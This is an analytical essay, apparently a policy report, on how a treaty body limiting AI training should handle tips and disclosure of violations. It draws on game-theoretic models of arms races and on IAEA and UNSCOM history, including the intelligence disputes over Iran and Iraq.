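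The treaty body could reduce the risk further by choosing reviewers from countries with few AI chips, whose governments would find the method harder to use. But the United States and China would probably insist on sending reviewers too, and they are among the parties best able to copy the method. If a method is dangerous enough, most governments may have to vote based only on what a few reviewers they approved in advance tell them, and B's allies will probably say that the reviewers were wrong.

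## How news of a violation can provoke others to race

A tip without technical detail can still provoke a reactive violation. Suppose country C has kept its developers below the treaty's computing limit, partly because it expected country B to do the same. If C then learns that B has trained a prohibited model, it has less reason to hold back.

### Two reasons to follow a violator

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) describe two ways that exposing a violation can weaken an international agreement. They accept the view, common in research on these agreements, that exposure often improves compliance because it reassures the states that comply and helps them punish those that don't.

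Carnegie and Carson call the first one pessimism. A state that breaks a rule everybody else seems to keep can expect a lot of disapproval. If the treaty body reveals that a dozen parties are cheating, another party that cheats has less to fear for its reputation. The idea comes from research in sociology and economics, which found that people underestimate how often others break rules that are hard to observe, such as tax laws, and may become more willing to break them once they learn the true rate. News of violations can affect C this way even if none of them harms it. The effect should be weak if everyone already assumes that cheating is common, and strongest when the rule is new, as an AI treaty's rules would be.

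The other mechanism is that a violation can threaten other states. B's model might help B design weapons or break into C's computers, so C may want a comparable model to defend itself. This applies only when one state's violation endangers another. A government that breaks human rights law by mistreating its own prisoners, for example, seldom makes its neighbours less safe.

Pessimism depends mainly on how many parties are cheating, but a single violation by the wrong country is enough to make another party feel threatened. The treaty body could try to avoid alarming that party by withholding the violator's name. But the party might then suspect whichever rival it fears most, which could alarm it more than the truth would.

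### When an enforcer would keep quiet

Carnegie and Carson build a formal model with three states: an enforcer that detects violations, a possible violator (B here), and a third state (C) that learns of B's violation only if the enforcer reveals it. B decides whether to violate. If it does, the enforcer either conceals the violation or reveals it and threatens punishment, and B then backs down or carries on. C moves last.

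C values each state that complies, including itself, at 10 points. It also gets a private benefit of 4 points from violating, and an extra security benefit of 9 points if B is violating too, because C can then match B. The numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

| C's payoff | C complies | C violates |
|---|---|---|
| B is complying | 20 | 14 |
| B is violating | 10 | 13 |

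C does better by complying if B complies, and by violating if B violates. Violating takes 6 points from C in every case (it loses 10 and gains 4) but adds 9 if B is also violating. C therefore expects to do better by violating when it thinks the chance that B is violating exceeds 6/9, or two-thirds.

Suppose the enforcer also gains 10 points for each state that complies and loses 1 point if it conceals a violation, because someone may find out later.

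| Situation | Enforcer reveals | Enforcer conceals |
|---|---|---|
| B would back down | 20 | 9 |
| B would carry on, C would not react | 10 | 9 |
| B would carry on, C would react | 0 | 9 |

The enforcer conceals B's violation only if it can't get B to reverse it and expects C to copy B. If B would back down, disclosure is safe even when C is nervous, because C learns about the violation and that it has ended at the same time.

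Concealment works only if C keeps complying when it hears nothing. C knows that silence can mean either that B is complying or that the enforcer has found a violation it can't reverse. Suppose C gives B a 70 per cent chance of complying from the start, and the enforcer a 50 per cent chance of being able to force B back if it doesn't. There is then a 70 per cent chance that B complies and a 15 per cent chance that the enforcer hides a violation. If C hears nothing, the chance of a hidden violation is therefore 15 in 85, or about 18 per cent, so C complies. If C gave B only a 30 per cent chance and the enforcer 10 per cent, the chance of a hidden violation would be 68 per cent, and C would break the treaty even though it had heard of no violation by B.

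The enforcer in the model knows for certain what B has done, while a treaty body often has only a tip. In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, the chance of a violation was 24 per cent after one tip and 65 per cent after two independent tips. Both figures are below the two-thirds at which C would act, so C would wait for the inspection. But if C feared B more, and valued matching B at 30 points instead of 9, C would act at 20 per cent, and one tip would be enough to provoke it.

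Carnegie and Carson's model supports only one of the two mechanisms, the security benefit. For simplicity, they assume that an extra complying state is worth the same to C however many others comply, so the overall rate of cheating can't affect C's choice. Without the security benefit, C would comply whatever B did. Their argument for the other mechanism, pessimism, therefore rests on the sociology and on what officials wrote at the time.

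### Thirteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson test the model on American intelligence about 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes active after 1967. For each, they used declassified documents to judge whether American officials thought they could stop the programme and whether those officials expected other countries to respond with weapons of their own. The United States concealed what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In all five cases, officials doubted that they could reverse the programme and saw a high risk of imitation. In the other eight, at least one of these conditions was missing, and the United States disclosed what it knew.

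By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to make Israel give it up. Officials worried that Egypt and Syria would ask the Soviet Union for nuclear protection, and that countries further away would be less willing to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," Kissinger wrote that summer. In September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the programme secret. The *New York Times* reported on the programme the next year. Officials had expected some leaks, but hoped that enough doubt would remain to restrain other countries.

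American officials were just as worried about imitation when they discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in 1975, since Japan or North Korea might respond. But South Korea depended on American loans, military aid and protection. The officials quietly told countries that might sell South Korea nuclear equipment about the programme, and leaked the story to newspapers. In January 1976, South Korea suspended talks on buying a plant to extract plutonium, and that December it suspended the whole weapons programme.

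American officials had little hope of stopping Brazil's nuclear work, but they disclosed what they knew because the only likely imitator was Argentina, which did not seem to think Brazil meant to build a bomb. American pressure annoyed the Brazilian and Argentine governments so much that they put aside a quarrel and began to cooperate on nuclear technology.

All 13 cases fit the prediction, although Carnegie and Carson admit that the United States had several other reasons to protect Pakistan. Favouritism towards allies doesn't explain the pattern well, because Iraq and India were not allies and South Korea was. A wish to hide American weakness doesn't explain it well either, because Washington exposed Brazil and Argentina without expecting to change their minds.

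But the cases show only what American officials believed, and the officials may have been wrong. Nobody knows how many countries would have sought weapons if Washington had confirmed that Israel had them. The documents may also make the theory look stronger than it is, since an official who wanted to protect Israel for other reasons could have cited the danger of imitation as a respectable excuse. A policy of concealment also need not last. The Indian case covers the years up to 1978, but in 1995 Washington told Japan about India's test preparations because it wanted Japan's help to stop them.

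### When only the parties hear

Keeping a tip from the public would not remove the danger, because some of the parties, unlike the public, can respond to B's prohibited model by training their own. Carnegie and Carson count a private briefing to another government as publicity, so their argument also covers disclosure to parties.

Confidentiality may still help by reducing public pressure on governments to react. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned of an Israeli bomb as early as 1960, yet Kissinger thought the international consequences would follow only once Israel's possession became public knowledge. Carnegie and Carson suggest that domestic opinion may affect whether a government reacts. C's leaders might be content to wait for an inspection if they alone knew about B's building, but might find it hard to appear passive once newspapers reported it. But a government told in confidence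 can also react in secret, when few outsiders have reason to watch it.

C could also react much faster than a country that decides to build a nuclear weapon, which usually needs years. If C already has a declared data centre with 5,000 chips like B's, it could reach the MIRI drafts' limit in about six days, perhaps before inspectors knew whether B had done anything wrong.

Most parties have no such data centre, so the treaty body could tell them about B with little risk of a reactive violation. The danger comes from the few that have many chips and good developers, above all the United States and China, which would receive everything under the November 2025 draft. These two governments are also the best able to make B stop, so the state that other parties rely on to punish B may be the one most tempted to race it. This problem does not arise in Carnegie and Carson's model because its enforcer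 never considers breaking the rules itself.

In Ding's model of safety warnings, a public warning provokes the rival to speed up about 61 per cent of the time if it is the only channel. Ding then adds the option of a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders but is invisible to the rival. An advanced laboratory now gains only 0.25 points more by going public than by reporting confidentially, and it would lose 3 points if the rival sped up. It will therefore go public only if the chance of that is no more than 0.25/3, or about 8 per cent, and in equilibrium the rival speeds up that often. Together, the two channels reduce accidents more than six times as much as public warnings alone. This improvement depends on keeping the rival out of the confidential channel, whereas a treaty body that circulated tips to all parties would be sending them to rivals too.

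### What rivals do when they know each other's strength

Economists and AI researchers have studied the related question of whether competitors take more risks when they know how strong the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much each team would hate to see another succeed. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

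If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10 per cent risk of disaster, while one that is only 0.2 ahead accepts 80 per cent. Their formulas give these risks for a race between two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
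|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first three rows, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. With public knowledge, two strong teams will also be reckless if they are close in capability. The last row is an exception because enmity is lower and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but a treaty body could hardly keep developers from knowing their own capability.

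Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also matters, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state half a point ahead wins 62 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 95 per cent at 6. In the example they plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only above 6. At lower values, a state that learns it is level with its rival gains less by neglecting safety, while states that learn they are far apart still compete less. The warning in Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore holds mainly for races in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

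Neither model includes a treaty or the option to stop racing. They describe how recklessly C would race after it had given up on the agreement. The treaty might make that race more dangerous. If it had held all the leading countries to the same computing limit for several years, their capabilities would probably be closer than before, and in both models close rivals who know each other's strength take the greatest risks.

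*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. Four situations are possible, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both fear it too little, they race anyway, which is most likely when they are nearly level. If they are unequal, the leader may pause while the weaker state races. News of a violation changes the outcome only in the fourth situation, where each state is willing to pause as long as the other does. Unfortunately, a treaty is also most useful in that situation, because each state needs some assurance that the other will pause.

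Experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' positions in the race affected how safely they played, and that unsafe development could persist even when they faced substantial personal risk. C may therefore overreact if it hears that B is ahead. However, the paper's proposed remedies include more transparency and monitoring, because players took risks partly in response to what they thought their rivals would do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, the weaker state uses a risky technology before catching up only if the two sides are highly hostile and the weaker one is capable.

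### Why secrecy can also start a race

A party that hears nothing may assume the worst. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet Union kept the real numbers secret, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of how a state may take more risks when it wrongly believes it is far behind. They also mention Albert Einstein, who had supported work on an atomic bomb and later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

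The missile case is less clear because the United States built nearly all of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after discovering that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal. Disclosure can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the United States launched one less than four months later.

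Still, uncertainty about a rival's abilities and intentions is a standard explanation of arms races. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe how this uncertainty can push every side to escalate to avoid being exploited. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one country considers a reasonable precaution may look like aggression to another. If C quietly reserves chips in case B is cheating, B may take this as evidence that C is cheating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which could make each side more suspicious still.

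Carnegie and Carson give a similar warning about their own enforcer. Once parties know that it sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them, and one of them may arm against a violation that never happened. The enforcer can't solve this by promising to reveal everything, because it would have a strong reason to break the promise whenever it found a violation that it couldn't reverse and that others would copy. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation with less discretion could help. They think the IAEA may have gained stronger powers after 1990 partly because states feared the effects of American concealment, including the concealment of Iraq's programme. This supports a disclosure rule that the treaty body's director can't set aside case by case, although such a rule would sometimes require an announcement that did more harm than silence.

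*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the best formal support for openness. In its model, two firms (or countries) develop a technology that could destroy them both. Past a certain point, each would prefer to stop if the other did too. If each sees the other's actions immediately, one can stop first, confident that the other will notice and follow. When news is slow, the one that stops falls behind, and the risk of disaster continues until its rival finds out. If news is slow enough, neither gains by stopping alone, so both may race until disaster comes. In one of the paper's examples, this can happen once the average delay exceeds 15 periods.

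Faster news can also make things worse if each side suspects that the other will never stop. Each may then wait for proof before stopping, and faster news makes waiting less risky. In another example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the two can still agree to stop together. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, that agreement breaks down and both race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6 periods.

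In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the news that spreads is that a rival has stopped. For a treaty body, the nearest equivalent is an inspection result that clears a suspected site or shows that B has shut down its chips. The model therefore gives the body good reason to send such results to every party quickly, but much less reason to circulate an unconfirmed tip. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, find visibility just as important when there is no treaty and countries restrain each other only by threatening sabotage. They expect this arrangement to be stable only if countries can see each other's AI projects well.

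### When disclosure is the safer choice

Disclosure is safer while B's violation is still reversible. If B's run is half finished, the other parties can press B to stop and then monitor its chips. If B has a finished model, B can copy it to a disk, and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. C may still feel threatened even after B apologises and opens the building to inspectors. A government can promise to dismantle a reactor and let inspectors watch, which is probably why exposure worked better against South Korea than it would against a state that had already trained a prohibited model. The treaty body can also make disclosure safer by waiting a few days, if this lets it announce the violation and its end together.

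Credible enforcement makes B more likely to back down and gives C reason to expect punishment if it copies B. (Carnegie and Carson leave the second effect out of their model, in which only the original violator faces punishment.) A treaty body could therefore be fairly open about violations by small states that depend on others for chips and trade. Announcing a violation by the United States or China would be riskier, because either could block a finding against itself under the November draft.

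Finally, much depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. Abraham and colleagues find that states tend to accelerate when they value arriving first more than they fear the risks, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks seem greater. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in large markets firms may race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of people's mental work, even when reaching it would on average leave them worse off. A lead may also be worth less than it seems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that rivals could steal a leading model, or take away much of the lead by lesser means. Developers have also tended to catch up with each other's public models within months. If C expects to catch up with B that quickly, it can wait for the inspectors. But even a few weeks may seem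 too long if C believes that B's model will soon design a better one, which will then design one better still.

The hardest case is when a powerful country that nobody can punish has already finished a model that violates the treaty, and its rivals think the lead will be decisive. By Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, the treaty body should then say nothing. But the rivals most likely to react have the best intelligence services, and may well find out on their own. If they do, silence wouldn't prevent the race, and the other parties would eventually learn that the treaty body had known and not told them.

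## How control over disclosure can be abused

A treaty body allowed to keep quiet about a violation to avoid starting a race can also use that power to protect an ally. Governments can misuse a tip too. The government that supplies it can leave out inconvenient evidence or fabricate evidence, and the governments that receive it can use it to spy on the suspect, sabotage its computers or bomb them.

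Suppose the head of the treaty body learns that B and another party, D, both have hidden data centres, but announces only B's. Announcing D's might prompt D's rivals to start their own training runs, but D might also pay a large share of the treaty body's budget. The other parties can't judge the decision because they don't know about D's data centre.

Tariq Rauf, who used to coordinate verification policy at the IAEA, told Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* that the United States pays about 25 per cent of the agency's regular budget, and that this inevitably influences how the agency works. He also recalled a perception that Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei as head of the agency, was closer to Washington. Rauf thinks the agency's standing has since improved, but that such a perception is hard to dispel.

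Governments can protect their friends more openly by voting. In an interview titled *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999), Richard Butler, who led United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq in the late 1990s, argued that permanent members of the Security Council shouldn't use their vetoes to defend a friend that is breaking its arms control obligations. The November 2025 draft has no such limit, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself or an ally.

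### Selective and false tips

Suppose A photographs B's building on ten nights and finds it hot on three and cool on seven. A long training run would keep the chips busy every night, so the full set of images suggests something else, perhaps a factory with occasional night shifts. If A sends only the three hot images, the treaty body will probably draw the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence. It could guard against this by asking A for the whole series, or by buying commercial images of the other nights.

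A can also choose which countries to report. In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, the chance of a violation was 24 per cent for a building that A reported and about 2 per cent for one it didn't. If A reports only on its rivals, its tips are as reliable as before. But its silence about an ally's building is no longer evidence of compliance, so the chance of a violation there stays at 5 per cent instead of falling to about 2 per cent. Parties that don't know about this bias will worry too little about A's allies, and inspectors will spend their time in rival countries.

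A supplier can also go to the press if it dislikes what an international agency is doing with its evidence. In late 2012, officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a document containing calculations about the power of a nuclear weapon. Hibbs (2012) reports in *Intel Inside* that people in Vienna speculated that disgruntled Israeli or Western officials had leaked it to prevent negotiations with Iran. He concludes from his conversations that the IAEA had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. Readers saw the document without the agency's assessment, because its director general, Yukiya Amano, would neither confirm nor deny that the agency knew of it.

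Some tips are false. In 2003 ElBaradei concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. He was right, but the United States invaded that March. A treaty body that exposes a false tip may therefore fail to stop a government that has already decided to act on it.

A government may submit forged evidence without knowing it is forged. An exile who wants a foreign power to attack their home government has a motive to invent evidence, and an intelligence service may pass it on in good faith. Checking whether the submitting government is honest would not catch this.

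### The dispute over intelligence on Iran

The IAEA has argued about outside intelligence since 1991, when it discovered how much Iraq had hidden. Hans Blix, then its director general, proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him should assess tips from governments. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), in *IAEA Verification Activities*, describe the split that followed. Western governments supported Blix, while many developing countries feared that the agency would end up working for national intelligence services. In 1992 the board confirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information, but didn't settle how it should handle tips. (Maslov and Ustinov are Russian diplomats, writing in a personal capacity.)

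The argument became serious over Iran because the evidence was hard to check. In 2004 Western intelligence obtained documents, known as the "alleged studies", that appeared to describe work on nuclear weapons. In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, repeats a claim by the journalist Gareth Porter that the documents came from a member of the Mujahideen-e Khalq, an exiled group hostile to Iran's government. He adds that nobody showed Iran all of the material and that it contains errors nobody has satisfactorily explained.

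Jenkins also finds the timing of later intelligence suspicious. In autumn 2007, ElBaradei was close to resolving the agency's last questions about Iran, which would have taken away one way for Western governments to put pressure on the country. By early 2008, new information seemed to support the documents. The documents later formed the core of a 2011 assessment that helped persuade European governments to impose harsh sanctions.

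Jenkins admits that there is no proof of fabrication, and a motive to forge is weak evidence that somebody did. Iran has dismissed the agency's findings as resting on "fabricated Israeli intelligence", according to Ynet's *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for ‘sabotage’*, but the agency also had its own evidence from uranium particles found at Iranian sites. The particles show only that somebody handled uranium there, and can't establish whether every page of the alleged studies is authentic.

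In October 2014 Russia's representative on the board, Grigory Berdennikov, demanded a new rule requiring the agency to disclose the source of any information it used other than the results of its own inspections, and to be ready to defend that information in open discussion before the board. The accused state should also be able to defend itself publicly. According to Hibbs, Russia wanted this because it feared that bad information would give the United States a pretext to interfere with Russian allies, and because it disliked how the agency had handled evidence that a former Soviet weapons scientist had worked in Iran.

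The agency responds that it corroborates everything. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, Amano said that it "does not take any information at face value" and that it combines outside information with its other evidence to reach its own assessment. He was replying to the opposite criticism, from Israel's prime minister, who had complained at the United Nations that inspectors had done nothing with the Iranian archive that Israel stole and gave to the agency.

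Rauf says that suppliers of intelligence often insist on anonymity, and that some forbid the agency to show the accused state what they sent. Hibbs adds that a government may degrade its satellite photographs before handing them over, which hides how good its satellites are but makes the photographs harder to authenticate.

The agency can't satisfy all three demands if Russia's is taken literally, because it can't both name a supplier and keep the name secret. Maslov and Ustinov describe a softer version of Russia's demand, in which the agency would use outside information only if it were ready to defend it in open discussion. It can sometimes do this without naming the supplier. If A's tip leads inspectors to 5,000 undeclared chips, the treaty body can defend its own photographs of the chips without mentioning A.

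The compromise fails if B clears the building or keeps inspectors out, because the tip may then be the only evidence. It also fails for violations, such as banned research, that leave little for inspectors to find. The treaty body would have to drop the case or ask the parties to trust evidence they couldn't see.

A reasonable rule would let secret intelligence justify questions and an inspection, but not prove a violation by itself. Rauf takes a similar view. Refusing entry wouldn't fully protect B, because the MIRI drafts require it to admit inspectors and anyone can see whether it did. If B refused, the treaty body could announce that B had broken the inspection rule without claiming to know what was in the building.

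Rauf and Robert Kelley, a former American weapons scientist who also worked at the agency, would go further and have the accusing state present its case before the board and the accused state answer. This would satisfy Russia and make false accusations more embarrassing, but a supplier that needed anonymity would probably stay silent. They also warn that inspectors shouldn't become a "feedback loop" that tells intelligence services whether their information was right. Otherwise, A could submit a guess about a military site in B and learn from the inspectors whether it was right.

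The lack of agreed rules has made it harder for the IAEA board to act together. In 1993 the board agreed without a vote to call on North Korea to open two sites. In June 2020, after questions that followed Israel's delivery of Iran's nuclear archive, it called on Iran to open two sites, but Russia and China voted against and seven countries abstained. Iran objected that it had no obligation to answer questions based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services.

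### How spying damaged the inspectorate in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraqi security units kept moving material to hide it from the inspectors, so UNSCOM decided to listen to the units' radio traffic. According to Time magazine, an American inspector, Scott Ritter, obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks.

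At UNSCOM's request, the United States also installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages. But the units that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded its president, Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intelligence about weapons and kept the rest. The Clinton administration confirmed the operation after newspapers reported it in January 1999, and argued that Iraq was to blame for giving both jobs to the same units, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

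Other claims are less certain. The newspapers' sources, in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, said the information had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that Annan's confidants said he was convinced the United States had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam's security. Officially, Annan's office said he knew of no such activity.

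That March the *Post* described a second operation. American technicians had allegedly hidden antennas in equipment that transmitted pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the interception had nothing to do with finding banned weapons, and that UNSCOM didn't know about it. An American official told Gellman that Washington hadn't wanted to depend on a "multinational body" for access. The CIA reportedly told Duelfer but not Butler or his predecessor. The White House and State Department refused to comment directly, so this account rests on unnamed officials.

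Butler told Scoblic that he had refused some proposed intelligence operations and didn't know whether anyone had bypassed him. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments, and Butler did know that members of his staff were leaking reports to the governments that had sent them. He said he wasn't talking about Americans.

Iraq had stopped the inspections in August 1998 and ended the monitoring of its sites that October, before the newspaper reports appeared. But the reports made it harder to send inspectors back. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found officials and diplomats pessimistic about UNSCOM's survival, and some worried about other UN disarmament work. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, whose inspectors never returned to Iraq.

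A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that future inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible. By contrast, the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would place auditors supplied by the United States and China inside selected high-risk organisations, and have the two countries interview researchers. If B is a smaller country whose best engineers work in those organisations, it may see the auditors as spies with diplomatic protection.

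### Iran's accusations in 2025 and 2026

Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of passing information to their enemies. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iranian outlets published documents that supposedly showed Rafael Grossi, now the agency's director general, coordinating with Israel since 2016. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June.

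The documents prove little on their own. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) mentions a request for an "immediate meeting" between Grossi and Israel's representative in May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador to the agency, not its head, and ambassadors meet routinely.

A more serious allegation is that Israel secretly received Iran's confidential correspondence with the agency. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* attributes it to sources who spoke to the Iranian news agency Fars. Even if Israel had the letters, it might have got them from an agency employee, another government or its own hackers, without Grossi's help. Iran has also apparently obtained and analysed confidential agency documents. Grossi said so three days before the board's vote, and an agency report to member states cited "conclusive evidence"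 of it, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

The accusations continued in November 2026, when Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi had effectively become an enemy and was relaying information to others. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) gives no evidence for the accusation and reports that the IAEA did not immediately respond.

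There is much better evidence that the agency's confidential reports leak. On 13 November it circulated one about Iran to its member states, and the Associated Press and Reuters both saw it that day. Iran has also vowed legal action over a leak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. These leaks suggest that an AI treaty body should expect anything it sends to every party to become public within hours, though they don't show that inspectors help anyone choose bombing targets.

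Rauf rejects the idea that the agency's reports caused the attacks, although he understands why people connect the two when bombs fall soon after a report. Israel can hardly have planned its campaign in the day after the board's vote. The vote may still have made the bombing easier to justify, which would give Iran a grievance even if nobody leaked anything.

Iran's parliament and government responded by enacting a law in July 2025 that suspended cooperation with the agency. They cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. By November the agency still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025, and the only Iranian facility it had inspected since then was the Bushehr power plant. It also couldn't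 verify what had happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The agency should normally check this material every month.

A new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows how confidentiality and the threat of attack have become linked. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, but they cancelled. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

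Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The agency replied that it was ready to resume inspections at short notice and suggested gradual steps. Later that month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

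The bombing probably did far more harm to cooperation than any leak. Iran might be hiding the plant because it is enriching uranium there for a weapon. But it would also want to hide a purely peaceful plant, since another government might bomb it. Outsiders can't infer Iran's motive just from its refusal to let inspectors in.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal model of this problem, in which one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it, attack it or start arming too. An agreement can work only if monitoring reveals enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, but not so much that the second state would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the agreement.

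A simplified example shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose B gains 6 points if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if A catches it. A gets 8 points from keeping the agreement and, without any monitoring, would get 6 from attacking B. But inspections also reveal where B's defences are weak, so each extra 10 percentage points in the chance of catching B adds 0.4 points to the value of an attack. If inspectors conceal most military details, the increase is only 0.2 points.

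| Chance of catching B | B's expected gain from cheating | A's gain from attacking, ordinary inspections | A's gain from attacking, details concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 55% | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| 70% | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The agreement holds only if B loses by cheating and A loses by attacking. With ordinary inspections, B stops cheating only when the chance of detection exceeds 60 per cent, but A prefers to attack once that chance exceeds 50 per cent, so no level of inspection works. If inspectors conceal the details, a 70 per cent chance of detection meets both conditions.

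Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in Iraq. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam's palaces and his security service's sites, where a visit might have helped somebody kill or overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 partly because it couldn't be sure the programmes had been suspended.

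Coe and Vaynman also argue that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That seems too confident. As they acknowledge, Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and some American officials might have wanted Saddam gone whatever inspectors found. But they are convincing on the narrower point that a state with no banned weapons can still have a good reason to keep inspectors out.

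A party's refusal to open a building is weaker evidence of hazardous AI development if the building holds other secrets. B's refusal to open an aluminium smelter would be suspicious, but B might refuse to open a military headquarters with a few hundred chips in the basement even if it were using the chips only for permitted work.

Governments have sometimes found ways round the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Treaties in the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't let Soviet inspectors do the same in America. The final treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing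 the design of permitted ones. A rough equivalent for AI would be a chip that reported only how much training it had done.

Another solution is to let an international organisation see everything and tell the parties only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the organisation, and they cite UNSCOM as an example of how that trust can fail. The November 2025 draft gives up most of this protection because a small country would have to let the United States and China see its chip registers and inspection results. The United States and China could probably find its large data centres by satellite anyway, but not the layout of the power supply or which building held the best chips.

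### The drafts' "protective actions"

Both MIRI drafts allow parties to attack AI projects. Under Article XII of the September 2025 treaty, a party may take "protective actions" when there is "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is doing, or is about to do, prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. The permitted actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. The November agreement has almost the same article.

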